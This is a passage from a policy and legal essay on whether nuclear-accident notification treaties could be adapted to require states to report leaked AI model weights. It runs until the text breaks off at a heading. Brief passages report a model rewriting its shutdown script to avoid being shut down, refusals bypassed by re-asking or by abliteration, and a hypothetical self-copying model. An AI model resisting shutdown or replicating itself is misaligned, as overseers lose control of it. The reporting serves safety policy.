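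The weakness of the Community decision is that a government has no duty to notify if it takes no widespread protective measures. No member state took such measures over the 2017 ruthenium release, so the decision did not require any of them to notify. If Mayak had been in a member state, the duty would have depended on whether the authorities restricted food or moved people nearby, and a government that wanted to deny the release would probably have done neither.

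| Rule | What sets it off | Fukushima | Ruthenium, if it came from Mayak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 1 (binding) | Possible significance in another state | Arguable; Japan used Article 3 | Doubtful |
| General emergency (IAEA guidance) | Plant conditions that call for urgent protection off the site | Yes, once cooling failed | Unclear |
| Transnational emergency (IAEA standard) | Actual, potential or perceived significance for more than one state | Yes | Yes |
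| Decision 87/600 (as if it applied to the source state) | Widespread protective measures at home | Yes, within a day | Only if the authorities took such measures |

### The attempt to amend the convention

In June 2011, three months after Fukushima, Russia proposed amendments, which Burns describes in a note. A state would have had to report specified information within 24 hours, including a preliminary rating on the event scale, make its environmental monitoring data accessible, and post the data on its authority's website. The amendments would have changed the speed and content of reporting but not the effect test, so the 24-hour deadline would not have helped in 2017 unless Russia had first accepted that Article 1 applied.

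In September 2011 the IAEA's General Conference endorsed an action plan that called on states to consider proposals to amend the convention. A diplomatic conference could meet only if a majority of the parties asked for one, and a majority did not. Burns notes that no nuclear safety convention changed as a result of Fukushima, and regards this as a sensible preference for technical improvements over treaty revision. That defence is fair where states cooperate, as Japan broadly did, but less convincing where a state denies an accident, because its government can refuse to use the improved procedures.

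During Fukushima, the IAEA's public statements did not forecast how the accident might develop or what its consequences might be, because that was outside the agency's remit. The action plan adopted afterwards gave it the task of analysing possible consequences and likely scenarios in an emergency at a nuclear power plant, and in 2013 the General Conference confirmed that this covered all nuclear and radiological emergencies. The source state still decides whether to notify, but the IAEA can now publish a different assessment of the effects.

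### What makes silence costly

Neighbouring countries' measurements have been the stronger check on a silent government. On 28 April 1986, radiation alarms went off at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres from Chernobyl. Staff first suspected their own reactor. After they ruled it out, the mixture of isotopes and the wind direction pointed to the Soviet Union. Moscow announced the accident that evening.

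European laboratories can now detect much lower levels of radioactivity. The Milan laboratory belongs to a network that European countries set up after Chernobyl to share precise measurements. Its detectors can register a ten-millionth of a becquerel per cubic metre, about 1.5 million times less than the Romanian peak in 2017. After Fukushima, 37 states sent monitoring data to the IAEA, and the organisation that runs a worldwide network of stations to detect secret nuclear tests contributed its own.

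In 2017, detection of the release did not lead Russia to admit responsibility. Instruments showed that something had escaped, roughly how much, and from which region. But IRSN's grid points were two degrees apart, more than 200 kilometres from north to south, and the suspected area contained at least two nuclear sites. Proving which plant was responsible required access that Russia controlled. Russia's silence led to suspicion, an awkward inquiry and a published study naming Mayak, but almost two years later it was still denying responsibility.

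The fallout from Chernobyl in 1986 was so heavy, and its mix of isotopes so characteristic of a damaged reactor, that denying the accident would have been pointless within days. A government could more easily deny a small release, and could deny a theft of model weights more easily still, because there is no equivalent of a radiation detector for stolen weights.

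## Whether "transboundary" still separates cases when the release is a digital copy

An official deciding whether Article 1 requires a notice about leaked weights would have little evidence beyond the developer's own. With some rewording, the conditions about the accident, the facility and the release would still exclude some leaks, but the condition that the release may cross a border would exclude almost none. The decision would therefore depend almost entirely on the undefined phrase about significance.

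Suppose a company based in the United States runs its model on rented cloud machines in data centres in Ireland and Singapore. An intruder breaks into the Irish site and copies the weights.

### Theft as an "accident"

The IAEA (2024) applies its safety requirements to emergencies whatever their cause. The lawyers Novotná and Handrlica take the same view of the 1986 convention in *Playing with Fire at the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant*. Writing about a Ukrainian plant that Russian forces have occupied since March 2022, they argue that an accident caused by a military attack would "undeniably" fall under the treaty. An accident caused by hacking a reactor would presumably fall under it too.

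In such cases, though, the deliberate act makes radioactive material escape, which a theft need not do. If a thief drives a sealed caesium source across a border, there is no release until somebody opens the container, and until then Article 1 does not apply unless one is likely. In 1987, scavengers in Goiânia, Brazil, took such a source from an abandoned clinic and opened it, and four people died.

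States dealt with the theft of nuclear material in a separate treaty, the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, opened for signature in March 1980. Article 5, as reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Security* (2026), requires a state to take steps to inform others "as soon as possible" of any theft, robbery or other unlawful taking, or of a credible threat of one. The state has discretion over which states "appear to it to be concerned", but the event or threat itself triggers the duty, so the state doesn't have to forecast any effect abroad first.

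The 2005 amendment, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2005), added a rule that, after sabotage, a state must inform others only if "in its view" they are likely to be radiologically affected. The rule for theft has a different trigger, which makes sense because a thief can take stolen material anywhere, while material released by sabotage goes where the wind carries it.

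This is the closest treaty precedent for stolen weights, but it is weak. The state need only take "appropriate steps" in accordance with its national law, and it may withhold information that would jeopardise its security. The treaty covers only material used for peaceful purposes. Much of Article 5 also concerns recovering the material, which would achieve little with a file that the thief may have copied many times.

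A drafter can settle the question by replacing "accident" with "loss of exclusive control, whatever its cause", which covers both the intruder in Ireland and an engineer's mistake. But "accident" is also the only word in Article 1 that excludes planned releases, so the new wording would cover those too.

### Which state is the source state

A facility covered by the 1986 convention is usually a building in one country, whose government has jurisdiction over both the building and its operator. In the example, the developer is under American jurisdiction and the data centre is under Irish jurisdiction. Article 1 covers the facilities and activities of a state and of "persons or legal entities under its jurisdiction or control", so both governments could be the source state.

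The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) contains a rule for such overlaps. The Commission is a United Nations body of lawyers that drafts rules for states to consider, and these articles are not a treaty. The General Assembly took note of them, according to an introduction on the United Nations website by the lawyer who steered the drafting. The United Nations' *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015) lists no treaty based on them. But they are a careful attempt to say when one state's activities become another state's concern.

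The Commission treats territory as the dominant criterion, so when two states have competing jurisdiction, the state where the activity takes place has to comply, which in the example is Ireland. The Commission makes an exception for a foreign ship passing through a state's territorial sea, where the duty falls on the flag state, but only because international law limits the coastal state's jurisdiction there. Ireland has accepted no similar limit on its jurisdiction over a rented server.

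The Irish government may know nothing about the leak. The people watching the logs work for the developer in the United States, and Irish officials may not know which models are on the machines. Novotná and Handrlica argue that Russia would have to notify first of an accident at Zaporizhzhia, although Ukraine has jurisdiction over the plant, because the state in factual control can gather the information most efficiently. By the same reasoning, the duty to report the leak should fall on the United States, whose company has the evidence.

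Neither rule is quite right alone. The Commission adds that where several states have jurisdiction at once, they should comply individually and, when appropriate, jointly. For leaks this seems the safer default, because it would be worse for each government to assume that the other had sent the warning than for the two to give different accounts of one theft, as they might. The United States worried in 1986 that overlapping duties would cause confusion in a crisis. A drafter could give the main duty to the state where the developer has its headquarters, and require any other state with jurisdiction to notify if it learns of the leak first.

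Customers and outside testers may also hold copies of the weights. If a customer in a third country leaked them, the developer might find out from a public forum. A headquarters rule still identifies one government that must act, but that government might have only second-hand information.

The word "facility" also fits weights poorly because a developer can move them to another site in an afternoon. The Commission declined to annex a list of activities to its articles, partly because fast-changing technology would soon make the list out of date and partly because the risk depends on how and where people carry out the activity. It acknowledged that certain ultrahazardous activities, such as nuclear ones, already had special rules. A list of sites holding weights would probably be useless within months. A trigger that covers whoever has lawful custody of a listed model would not need updating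 each time the files moved.

### When the release happens

Weights can leave a developer's control in stages, and a drafter has to decide which stage counts as the release.

| Leak | Unauthorised copying | Transfer out | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside intruder | Gathers the files on a server inside the network | Sends them to an outside machine | Perhaps never |
| Insider | Copies the files to a portable drive | Carries the drive home | Posts a link, perhaps months later |
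| Folder left open | None needed | A stranger downloads the files | None needed |

Transfer out of the developer's systems is the nearest equivalent to radioactive material escaping from a plant, and it fits the usual meaning of a leak. If only publication counted, a government could steal a model and keep it secret without any notice being required, although that may be the theft other governments most want to hear about. Counting copies made inside the network would require notice even when an engineer put the files in the wrong directory and deleted them an hour later.

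If a third of a reactor's inventory escapes, it can do roughly a third of the harm, but a thief who has copied a third of a model's weights has very little, because the model passes every request through all its layers and most of them are missing. Under a cap of 1 megabit per second, a thief would copy only about a third of a one-terabyte file in 30 days. If the developer cuts the connection then, it can reasonably report that no usable release has happened. Without the cap, the thief would probably have had the whole file before anyone noticed.

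An encrypted file is unusable without its key, so the release would happen when the key got out, which could be much later and by another route.

Article 1 also covers a release that is "likely to occur". The closest equivalent is a developer finding an intruder in its network who has access to the weights, before there is any sign of a transfer. Whether a release is likely then depends on how long the intruder has been there and whether the developer can shut off the access. For the open folder, there was no release if complete logs show no download. But if the developer kept no logs and the folder was public for a week, someone may well have taken the files, because automated scanners constantly look for exposed storage.

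A theft discovered late can still meet the condition. Article 1 covers a release that has already happened, and the Commission explains that "without delay" in its own article on emergencies means immediately upon learning of the emergency. On that reading, a theft in January that the developer discovers in July requires a notice in July.

### Why the border condition excludes almost nothing

Most accidents at the facilities listed in Article 1, such as a worker receiving too high a dose or liquid spilling inside a building, release nothing beyond the site. When material does escape, distance, wind and quantity determine which countries it reaches, and an official can estimate all three. The border condition therefore excludes most accidents without anyone having to decide what "significance" means.

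It helps to write the test out. Article 1 is satisfied if there is at least one other state, *s*, for which two statements are both true:

- C(*s*): the release may reach *s*.
- S(*s*): the release could matter for safety in *s*.

C(*s*) is true for a few states or none when the release is a plume, depending on the accident, but for practically every state in every case when it is a copied file. Light in a fibre-optic cable covers the 20,000 kilometres to the far side of the world in about a tenth of a second, so sending the file there takes about as long as sending it next door. Once C(*s*) is always true, the trigger reduces to whether S(*s*) is true anywhere in the world.

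Some leaks would still fail the border condition. Police might arrest an employee an hour after the theft and find the only drive still in a bag, with evidence that nobody had connected it to anything. But because the condition includes releases that "may" cross a border, the source state has to rule out a second copy, which can take weeks of forensic work. Article 2 requires notice "forthwith", and in the first hours the state will nearly always have to conclude that the file may cross a border.

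The condition also tests for the wrong thing, because Article 1 requires the material itself to cross a border. Suppose a thief near the developer runs the model on a local server and uses it to break into hospitals on another continent. The harm occurs abroad even though the weights never leave the source state. The International Law Commission's definition of "transboundary harm" fits this case far better, because it depends on where the harm occurs, whether or not the states share a border. But that definition would not separate cases either, because anyone with an internet connection can reach computers in other countries.

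In the Irish data centre example, whether the theft was transboundary might depend on which country is the source state. If it is the United States, the weights had lawfully left its territory before anyone stole them. If it is Ireland and the intruder is in Dublin, the stolen copy has not yet crossed a border. The two governments could therefore disagree, although the possibility of further copying should lead them to the same result.

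Cross-border criteria also fail elsewhere in AI policy. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that they are "permanently satisfied" when harm is continuous and spread around the world, though it was discussing harms such as psychological dependence on chatbots, not leaks.

Losing this filter affects enforcement as well as the number of notices, because the border condition is the part of the test that outsiders can check with weather records and their own monitors. Without it, the source state's decision whether to notify depends on the vaguest phrase in Article 1.

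### The case that effects are still uneven

A good argument against this conclusion is that a file's effects will differ between countries even if the file can reach all of them. The effects depend on who holds the copy, whether that holder can run it, whom the holder wants to harm and how well those targets are defended. On this view, the holder's intentions influence which states are exposed, as the wind does in a nuclear accident, and an official can still distinguish those states from others.

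The argument is strongest when one government steals a model and keeps it secret. That government can probably afford the hardware, has particular rivals, and has every reason to stop its copy from spreading. If it uses the model to spy on two neighbours, a small state on another continent may notice nothing for years.

| | Copy kept secret by one government | Copy posted publicly |
|---|---|---|
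| Who can run it | That government and those it shares with | Anyone who can buy or rent a suitable server |
| Who is most exposed | Its rivals and the targets of its spying | States with many poorly defended systems |
| What the source state knows early | Perhaps that there was an intrusion, seldom by whom | That the file is out, and roughly when |
| How the position can change | Another thief, an ally or an insider may spread it | Users shrink and modify it, and nobody can withdraw it |

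Publicly posting a model's weights affects countries unequally. Some have few people who could run a trillion-parameter model, but their hospitals and banks can still be attacked from abroad.

Events in 2017 support both sides. In April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that experts widely attributed to the US National Security Agency. In May the WannaCry malware used one of them, EternalBlue, and spread to some 150 countries within days. The damage was uneven because Microsoft had issued a fix in March, and organisations that had not installed it, including parts of Britain's health service, suffered most. But a tool that one government had kept secret caused harm around the world within weeks of its release, and distance from the United States gave no protection.

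The following month the NotPetya malware, which also used EternalBlue, struck mainly in Ukraine. Several Western governments later blamed Russian military intelligence. The malware spread to the Danish shipping company Maersk, which estimated its losses at 200 to 300 million dollars. A Danish official who knew exactly what the attackers intended still could not have concluded that Denmark was safe.

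A thief's intentions are also much harder to forecast than wind. A weather service can predict a plume's path for a few days and correct the forecast as readings arrive. After a theft, the source state may not know who the thief is for months, and the thief may sell the copy or change plans. Some states are at greater risk than others, but the official usually can't identify them in time.

More basically, uneven effects across countries do not help the border condition separate cases, because Article 1 requires significance only for "another State". If a stolen model threatens only three countries, the duty to notify arises just as it would if the model threatened all of them. Unevenness changes who most needs the warning, which is a matter for Article 2, but even that difference is brief because the IAEA forwards the notice to everyone.

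A possible exception is a government that steals a model solely to use it against the source state. If the source state knew this and could be confident that the copy would not spread further, it could conclude that no third state was affected. The only other state with an interest would be the one that stole the model, and a notice would only tell it that the theft had been discovered. But a source state could rarely know this much about a foreign intelligence service's plans, and it would be tempted to assume the exception applied.

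### Whether harm through software is "physical"

The word "physically" in Article 2 seems to limit which states must be notified, and perhaps the duty itself. The article refers to states that "are or may be physically affected as specified in article 1". The word may add nothing to Article 1, or it may exclude states that suffer only other kinds of harm. The difference hardly matters for fallout, because radioactive dust is physical. But under the second reading, a leak of weights could meet Article 1 and leave no affected state to notify. Under the 1986 convention, the IAEA would still receive the notice and pass it on. A treaty on weights without a similar central body would have a serious gap.

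The International Law Commission's 2001 articles set a similar limit, applying only to activities that risk significant harm across borders "through their physical consequences". The Commission added those words to keep the subject manageable by excluding harm that one state's monetary or socio-economic policy does to another. It explained that the activity itself must have a physical quality and that the consequences must result from that quality.

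Its example is a stockpile of weapons. The articles cover the risk that stored explosives go off by accident, because that risk comes from the properties of the material. Harm from using the weapons in war falls outside the articles, since stockpiling does not entail such use.

A June draft of the International Law Commission's (2001) commentary was stricter than the final version. It required a consequence that arises "in response to a natural law" and "not from an intervening policy decision". The Commission may have dropped both phrases to allow for longer chains of causation, and the general commentary does speak of tracing "several intermediate links" between an activity and the harm. But the final version keeps the weapons example, so the change probably made little difference.

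Software can cause physical harm. In December 2015 hackers took control of equipment at Ukrainian electricity companies and cut the power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. The Commission's definition of harm covers harm to persons, property and the environment, so it includes injury or death from a blackout. If "physical" describes the result, such an attack counts when carried out with a leaked model, as does a pathogen made with a leaked model's help, but espionage and propaganda do not.

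The Commission's test, however, also concerns how the harm comes about. The weights do nothing until someone runs the model, so the harm comes through that person's decision, as with the stockpiled weapon. On this reading the articles would also exclude the blackout and the pathogen, even though governments would probably fear these cases most. The nearest thing to a stockpile exploding by itself would be a running model that copied itself to other machines and damaged them without anyone telling it to. That harm would come from the properties of the model, so there would be a reasonable case for counting it.

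Neither version of the limit suits a duty to warn about weights. A limit based on the result would separate some cases, but it would exclude a leak that helps criminals empty bank accounts in ten countries. A limit based on the cause would exclude almost everything. A drafter could more simply omit "physically" and list the kinds of harm that count, whether or not someone causes them through software.

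### Deliberate publication

If a drafter replaces "accident" with a neutral word such as "event", the effect test also covers open-weight releases. The developer is within the source state's jurisdiction, the release is certain, and the file crosses borders on the day of publication. If leaking a model would matter for another state's safety, publishing an equally capable one presumably would too.

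The phrase "likely to occur" makes the result stranger, because the source state would have to notify other governments before a planned launch. A developer usually plans a publication weeks ahead, and from then on the release is more than likely. A rule about emergencies would then require advance notice for publishing software.

Nuclear law distinguishes accidents from planned releases. Since August 2023, Japan has been discharging treated water from Fukushima Daiichi into the Pacific. The water contains tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and China responded by banning Japanese seafood. Article 1 does not apply to the discharge, whatever its effects abroad, because it is a planned operation that the IAEA reviewed in advance, not an accident.

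There are still arguments for including publication. A government that has to protect its hospitals faces the same model whether a thief or the developer put it online, and a published model reaches more people than a secretly stolen one. A notice sent a month before the launch would give other governments time to prepare, which most notices of theft would not. Including publication would also remove a developer's temptation to publish stolen weights quickly and call the loss a release.

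That temptation is manageable if the duty arises when the developer loses exclusive control, because later publication would not cancel the duty. The other arguments are about advance consultation, for which international law already has a different procedure. Under the Commission's articles, states that a hazardous activity may affect are entitled to discuss the risk with the state of origin while it is still planning the activity, but they cannot veto the activity. Article 17 makes emergency notice a separate duty. States that want a say in open-weight releases could negotiate a similar consultation procedure outside a warning treaty. Governments that encourage open publication might also refuse to join a treaty that obliged them to report each important release as if it were an emergency.

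On balance, the trigger should leave out deliberate publication by excluding any publication the developer has authorised. Using the word "accident" instead would make it unclear whether theft is covered. With the exclusion based on authorisation, it would still count as a leak if an employee posted the weights without permission. It would also count if a developer meant to publish a small model but uploaded a larger one's files by mistake, because it authorised only the small one.

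The harder case is a company that deliberately publishes a model in violation of its own country's law. The developer has authorised the release, but its government has not and may have had no more warning than anyone else. Since the duty to notify belongs to the state, the exclusion should probably apply only where the publication was also lawful there. The government would then have to warn others about a file that anyone could already download, but it could at least report that the release was unlawful and what it was doing about it.

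## Judging whether a leak is significant for another state

A copied file can cross any border, so the duty to notify depends on whether a leak could be significant for safety in at least one other state. For a nuclear release, officials can judge this by the radiation dose. The sievert measures the energy that radiation deposits in the body, adjusted for the type of radiation and the organs it reaches. A millisievert from ruthenium therefore counts the same as one from caesium, and doses from different sources can be added together. Most governments limit the public's dose from planned activities to 1 millisievert a year. In 2017, anyone with the readings and a table of dose coefficients could calculate that the ruthenium cloud had little safety significance abroad.

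No single unit measures the danger of leaked model weights. A model's skill at breaking into computers can't be added to its skill at helping someone make a pathogen, so an official has to look separately at what the model can do in dangerous fields, whether its holder can remove the safeguards, what hardware the model needs, how far ahead of open models it is, what the holder wants, and how well other states can defend themselves. The developer can answer most of the questions about the model but will usually know little about the holder or other states' defences.

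### What the model can do in dangerous fields

Cyber attack is the danger that evaluators measure best. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, with the patch for each, and scores how powerful an attack the model builds. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran it on several models. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Mythos Preview, a closed model from the American developer Anthropic, scored 57 percent, and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 21 percent. The two models scored 93 and 91 percent on graduate-level science questions, so an official who looked only at general ability would have thought them nearly equal.

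CAISI switched off the closed models' outer filters for these tests. A leak should be judged the same way, because a stolen copy runs without them.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a longer test, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, captured the whole network in one of ten attempts, while the most capable closed models did so in six or seven of ten. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once somebody gave it a way in. The simulated network has no active defenders, so the result is weak evidence of whether Kimi K3 could capture the network of a well-run bank.

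There is much less evidence on biological weapons than on cyber attack. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), by the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, found that the model beat human baselines on some biology tests and might help with laboratory troubleshooting. DeepSeek, the model's Chinese developer, paid for the testing, but Concordia AI did not let it review the findings. CAISI's own biology test measures how often a model answers sensitive questions, and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are correct. Neither result shows how much closer a particular group would come to a weapon, so an official would have to rely mostly on expert opinion, whereas for cyber attack there would be a score.

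### Whether safeguards survive the leak

Recent tests show that a model's trained refusals give little protection. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused an attack task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit step by step. CAISI adds that open-weight models are vulnerable to abliteration, which edits a model's weights to remove its tendency to refuse.

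Concordia AI compared the DeepSeek model with and without added guardrails. Attacks that adapted to the model's answers lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and the guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points. In a test of whether it would let itself be shut down, the model rewrote the shutdown script in 40 percent of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12 percent with them. The shutdown result is weaker evidence because the model often showed signs of recognising this kind of test.

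Whether a model's protections can be removed therefore does little to distinguish one leak from another. It mainly means that an official should use the model's score with its protections off. The exception is a subject that the developer kept out of the training data, because a thief would have to teach it to the model.

### What it takes to run the model

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and was by far the largest open-weight model when Moonshot announced it in July 2026 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). At one byte per parameter, it needs about 2.8 terabytes of fast memory, or roughly three of the eight-chip servers that can just hold a one-trillion-parameter model, so someone who stole a model of that size could not run it at home.

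Renting cloud machines solves most of the hardware problem, and CAISI ran GLM-5.2 this way. AISI estimated that one long attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

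Hardware requirements thus affect who can use a leaked model, and how many copies they can run at once, more than whether anyone can use it. They matter most when the model is small. A leaked model that fits on one consumer graphics card is within reach of many more people than an equally capable one that needs three servers, so it deserves a higher rating.

### The lead over open models

A stolen model gives the thief little if anyone can already download one as good. An official can measure the thief's advantage as the lead over open models, meaning how many months the leaked model is ahead of the best open-weight model. The official can estimate this lead from published measurements of how far open models trail closed ones.

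Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had the score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and neither model had changed since. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, and then it drops. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also found that the gap resets with each release cycle, and put it at about 4.4 months when measured by the length of task that models can complete.

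| Who measured | When | What | Open models trail by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cyber attack | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber attack | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
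| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber attack | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |

The CAISI rows are based on release dates. CAISI found GLM-5.2 (released June 2026) similar to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall and to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on cyber attack.

The differences between these figures matter. If a theft took four months to discover, a lag of three months would already have passed, but a lag of seven would not. The choice of test accounts for some of the spread. *How far behind are open models?*, an online forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions and 4 to 6 months on tests with public ones. Developers can train towards questions they have seen, so the private figure is probably the better guide.

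All of these estimates compare open models with closed models that the public can use. A thief may take an unreleased model, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so an unreleased model's lead over open models is longer than the published lag. If open models trail by four months and the developer planned to release the stolen model four months after the theft, its lead is about eight months.

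### Developers' own risk tiers

Developers do some of this rating before any leak. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compared 12 developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they all set capability thresholds, the points at which a particular ability would pose severe risk and require new protections.

DeepSeek's internal policy uses three tiers that depend on comparison with other models. The company published a 12-page summary of the policy on its website on 3 December 2026. Cheng Qian's Chinese news report *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026) sets out the tiers, and ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) gives an account in English.

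| Tier | Compared with other models | Before DeepSeek publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Analysis against "red lines", mitigations, tests without guardrails, approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | No publication unless the analysis shows a documented margin below the red lines |

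The company assigns separate tiers for cyber attack, chemical and biological risk, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, because a model that trails on average may still lead in one of them. V4 Pro 0813 would probably rate L1 in all four, since Concordia AI found that it was below the best open and closed models in every field tested.

DeepSeek wrote the tiers to decide what to publish, but they translate easily into leads. A leaked L1 model has no lead, an L2 model has some, and an L3 model is ahead by at least the whole current gap. Such a rating also exists before the theft, just as the planning zone around a reactor exists before an accident, so nobody has to work it out in the first hours after it.

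The main weakness is that DeepSeek rates its own models. According to ChinaTechNews, it relies on expert judgement, without fixed numerical limits, and does not promise to publish its full analysis for top-tier models. Other developers' systems may not be much firmer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve of them against established risk-management practice and found that a company adopting all of its peers' leading practices would score 54 percent, compared with a median of about 18 percent. Tiers based on comparison also go out of date, so a model that was L3 when it was trained may be L1 by the time somebody steals it.

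### An invented example

Suppose a thief copies an unreleased model that leads open models by 8 months in cyber attack, and the developer discovers the theft after 3. If *L* is the lead on the day of the theft and *D* is the delay before discovery, the extra risk that remains is

*R* = *L* − *D*, or zero if *D* is larger.

Here *R* is 8 − 3 = 5 months. During those 5 months, the thief can do things that nobody can do with a downloaded model. If the lead were only 2 months, open models would have caught up a month before the discovery, and none of the lead would remain by this measure.

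| Lead at the theft | Discovered after | Extra risk remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 3 months | 5 months |
| 2 months | 3 months | None |
| 8 months | 9 months | None |
| Somewhere from 4 to 10 months | 3 months | 1 to 7 months |

The last row is closer to what a real official would have. *L* depends on when open models will catch up, so it is a forecast, like the predicted path of a plume. Other governments can check this forecast later, unlike one about a thief's plans, because open models' scores are public.

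The third row shows a defect. The thief had 8 months of exclusive use, perhaps against foreign hospitals or ministries, but the formula gives zero because the developer was slow to notice. Other states would still want to know, so they could search their networks for intrusions from that period. *R* measures only what a warning can still prevent, so a source state that relied on it alone would have less to report the longer it took to look for a leak.

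### What a lead in months misses

Open models may never match closed ones at cyber attack, the ability that matters here. On Raschka's general index, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. But in the joint British and American tests on ExploitBench, it never achieved the most severe outcome, in which the attacker can run any program on the target's machine. The strongest closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. AISI warned that the lag it had measured did not predict whether open models would repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Epoch AI's October figure suggests that open models are still following closed ones at cyber attack, but with a longer lag than in general ability.

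Open models catch up partly because developers choose to publish them. If DeepSeek applies its L3 rule strictly, it will keep its most dangerous models on its own servers, and other open developers may do the same. A stolen model could then stay ahead for years in the fields that worry governments most, even after open models had caught up in everything else.

The holder may also use the stolen model to build new ones. Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that three US security agencies accused Chinese AI companies in September 2026 of systematically training their own models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. A company that holds the weights can distill the model without an account the developer could close or a limit on the number of questions. It can also train the stolen model further.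 In the invented example, open models would overtake the stolen model after 8 months, but by then the holder might have a successor that open models had not overtaken. The holder would then still benefit from the theft, through a model that no longer looks like the original.

A drafter also has to define "open model." If the thief posts the weights online, the leaked model becomes the best open-weight model, and its lead over open models falls to zero just when the most people can use it. The comparison must therefore exclude the leaked model and anything derived from it.

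### What the holder wants and how well others can defend themselves

According to Liu Xiaojie (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, DeepSeek considers that a model's risk depends on its capability, its inclinations, the resources it can use and the setting in which it runs. After a theft, the holder controls the last three, since it can retrain the model's inclinations, connect it to any tools and choose its targets. The developer's assessment of its own service therefore covers only the capability of the stolen model.

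As WannaCry and NotPetya showed, a holder's aims are hard to learn and can change, so it seems sensible to let them raise a leak's significance rating but never lower it. Evidence that the thief has attacked hospitals before is a reason to treat the leak of a moderately capable model as significant, but a guess that the thief only wants to copy the technology is a poor reason not to notify other states.

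AISI regards the gap between closed and open models as time for other states to prepare their defences. Defenders with access to the strongest closed models can use them to repair systems before similar abilities become available without safeguards. A theft takes that time away, at least against the thief. How much of it a warning can restore depends on the defender. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a dispute over this. The head of Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, says his company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against a breach and that such systems can stop many more attacks. A critic replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Both may be right about different organisations, which makes it hard for an official to rate a whole country.

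### Why two states can rightly disagree

In the invented theft with 5 months remaining, the leak could be a nuisance to one state and a serious danger to another, without either misjudging the facts. The first state has a large technology sector whose security teams already use closed models as strong as the stolen one. The second runs its hospitals on old software, cannot buy access to those models and will not use Chinese ones. Raschka found that the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, so the second state's defenders would have weaker tools than the thief.

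Radiation limits differ between countries for similar reasons. Since 2012, Japan has allowed at most 100 becquerels of caesium per kilogram of ordinary food. The Codex Alimentarius, the United Nations food-standards programme, sets a guideline of 1,000 for international trade, and the US Food and Drug Administration uses 1,200. Japan and Codex both start from a dose of about 1 millisievert a year. Much of the tenfold difference between their limits comes from their assumptions about diet. Codex assumes that a tenth of what people eat is contaminated, while Japan, which had an accident on its own territory, assumed half. The US agency starts from 5 millisieverts, so its limit also reflects a different view of how much risk is acceptable.

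Some differences cannot be defended this way. In May 1986 the West German federal commission on radiological protection recommended a limit of 500 becquerels of iodine-131 per litre of milk, while the state of Hesse chose 20. Differences in milk consumption could not explain this gap. The Swiss expert complained of this sort of uneven reading in 1986.

Because all these limits convert into sieverts, anyone can tell how much of a disagreement comes from different circumstances and how much from different attitudes to risk. Governments could not do that with ratings of a leaked model. Two governments might both rate a leak "serious", one because its hospitals are exposed and the other because it dislikes the country where the developer is based.

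The disagreement matters less for the duty to notify than it might seem, because a leak has to be significant for only one state to trigger that duty. The source state therefore has to consider the most exposed state, but it knows little about that state's defences. It could ask governments to declare in advance what they would regard as significant, but if one government set a very low threshold, every leak would be notifiable.

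### Threshold, ranking or judgement

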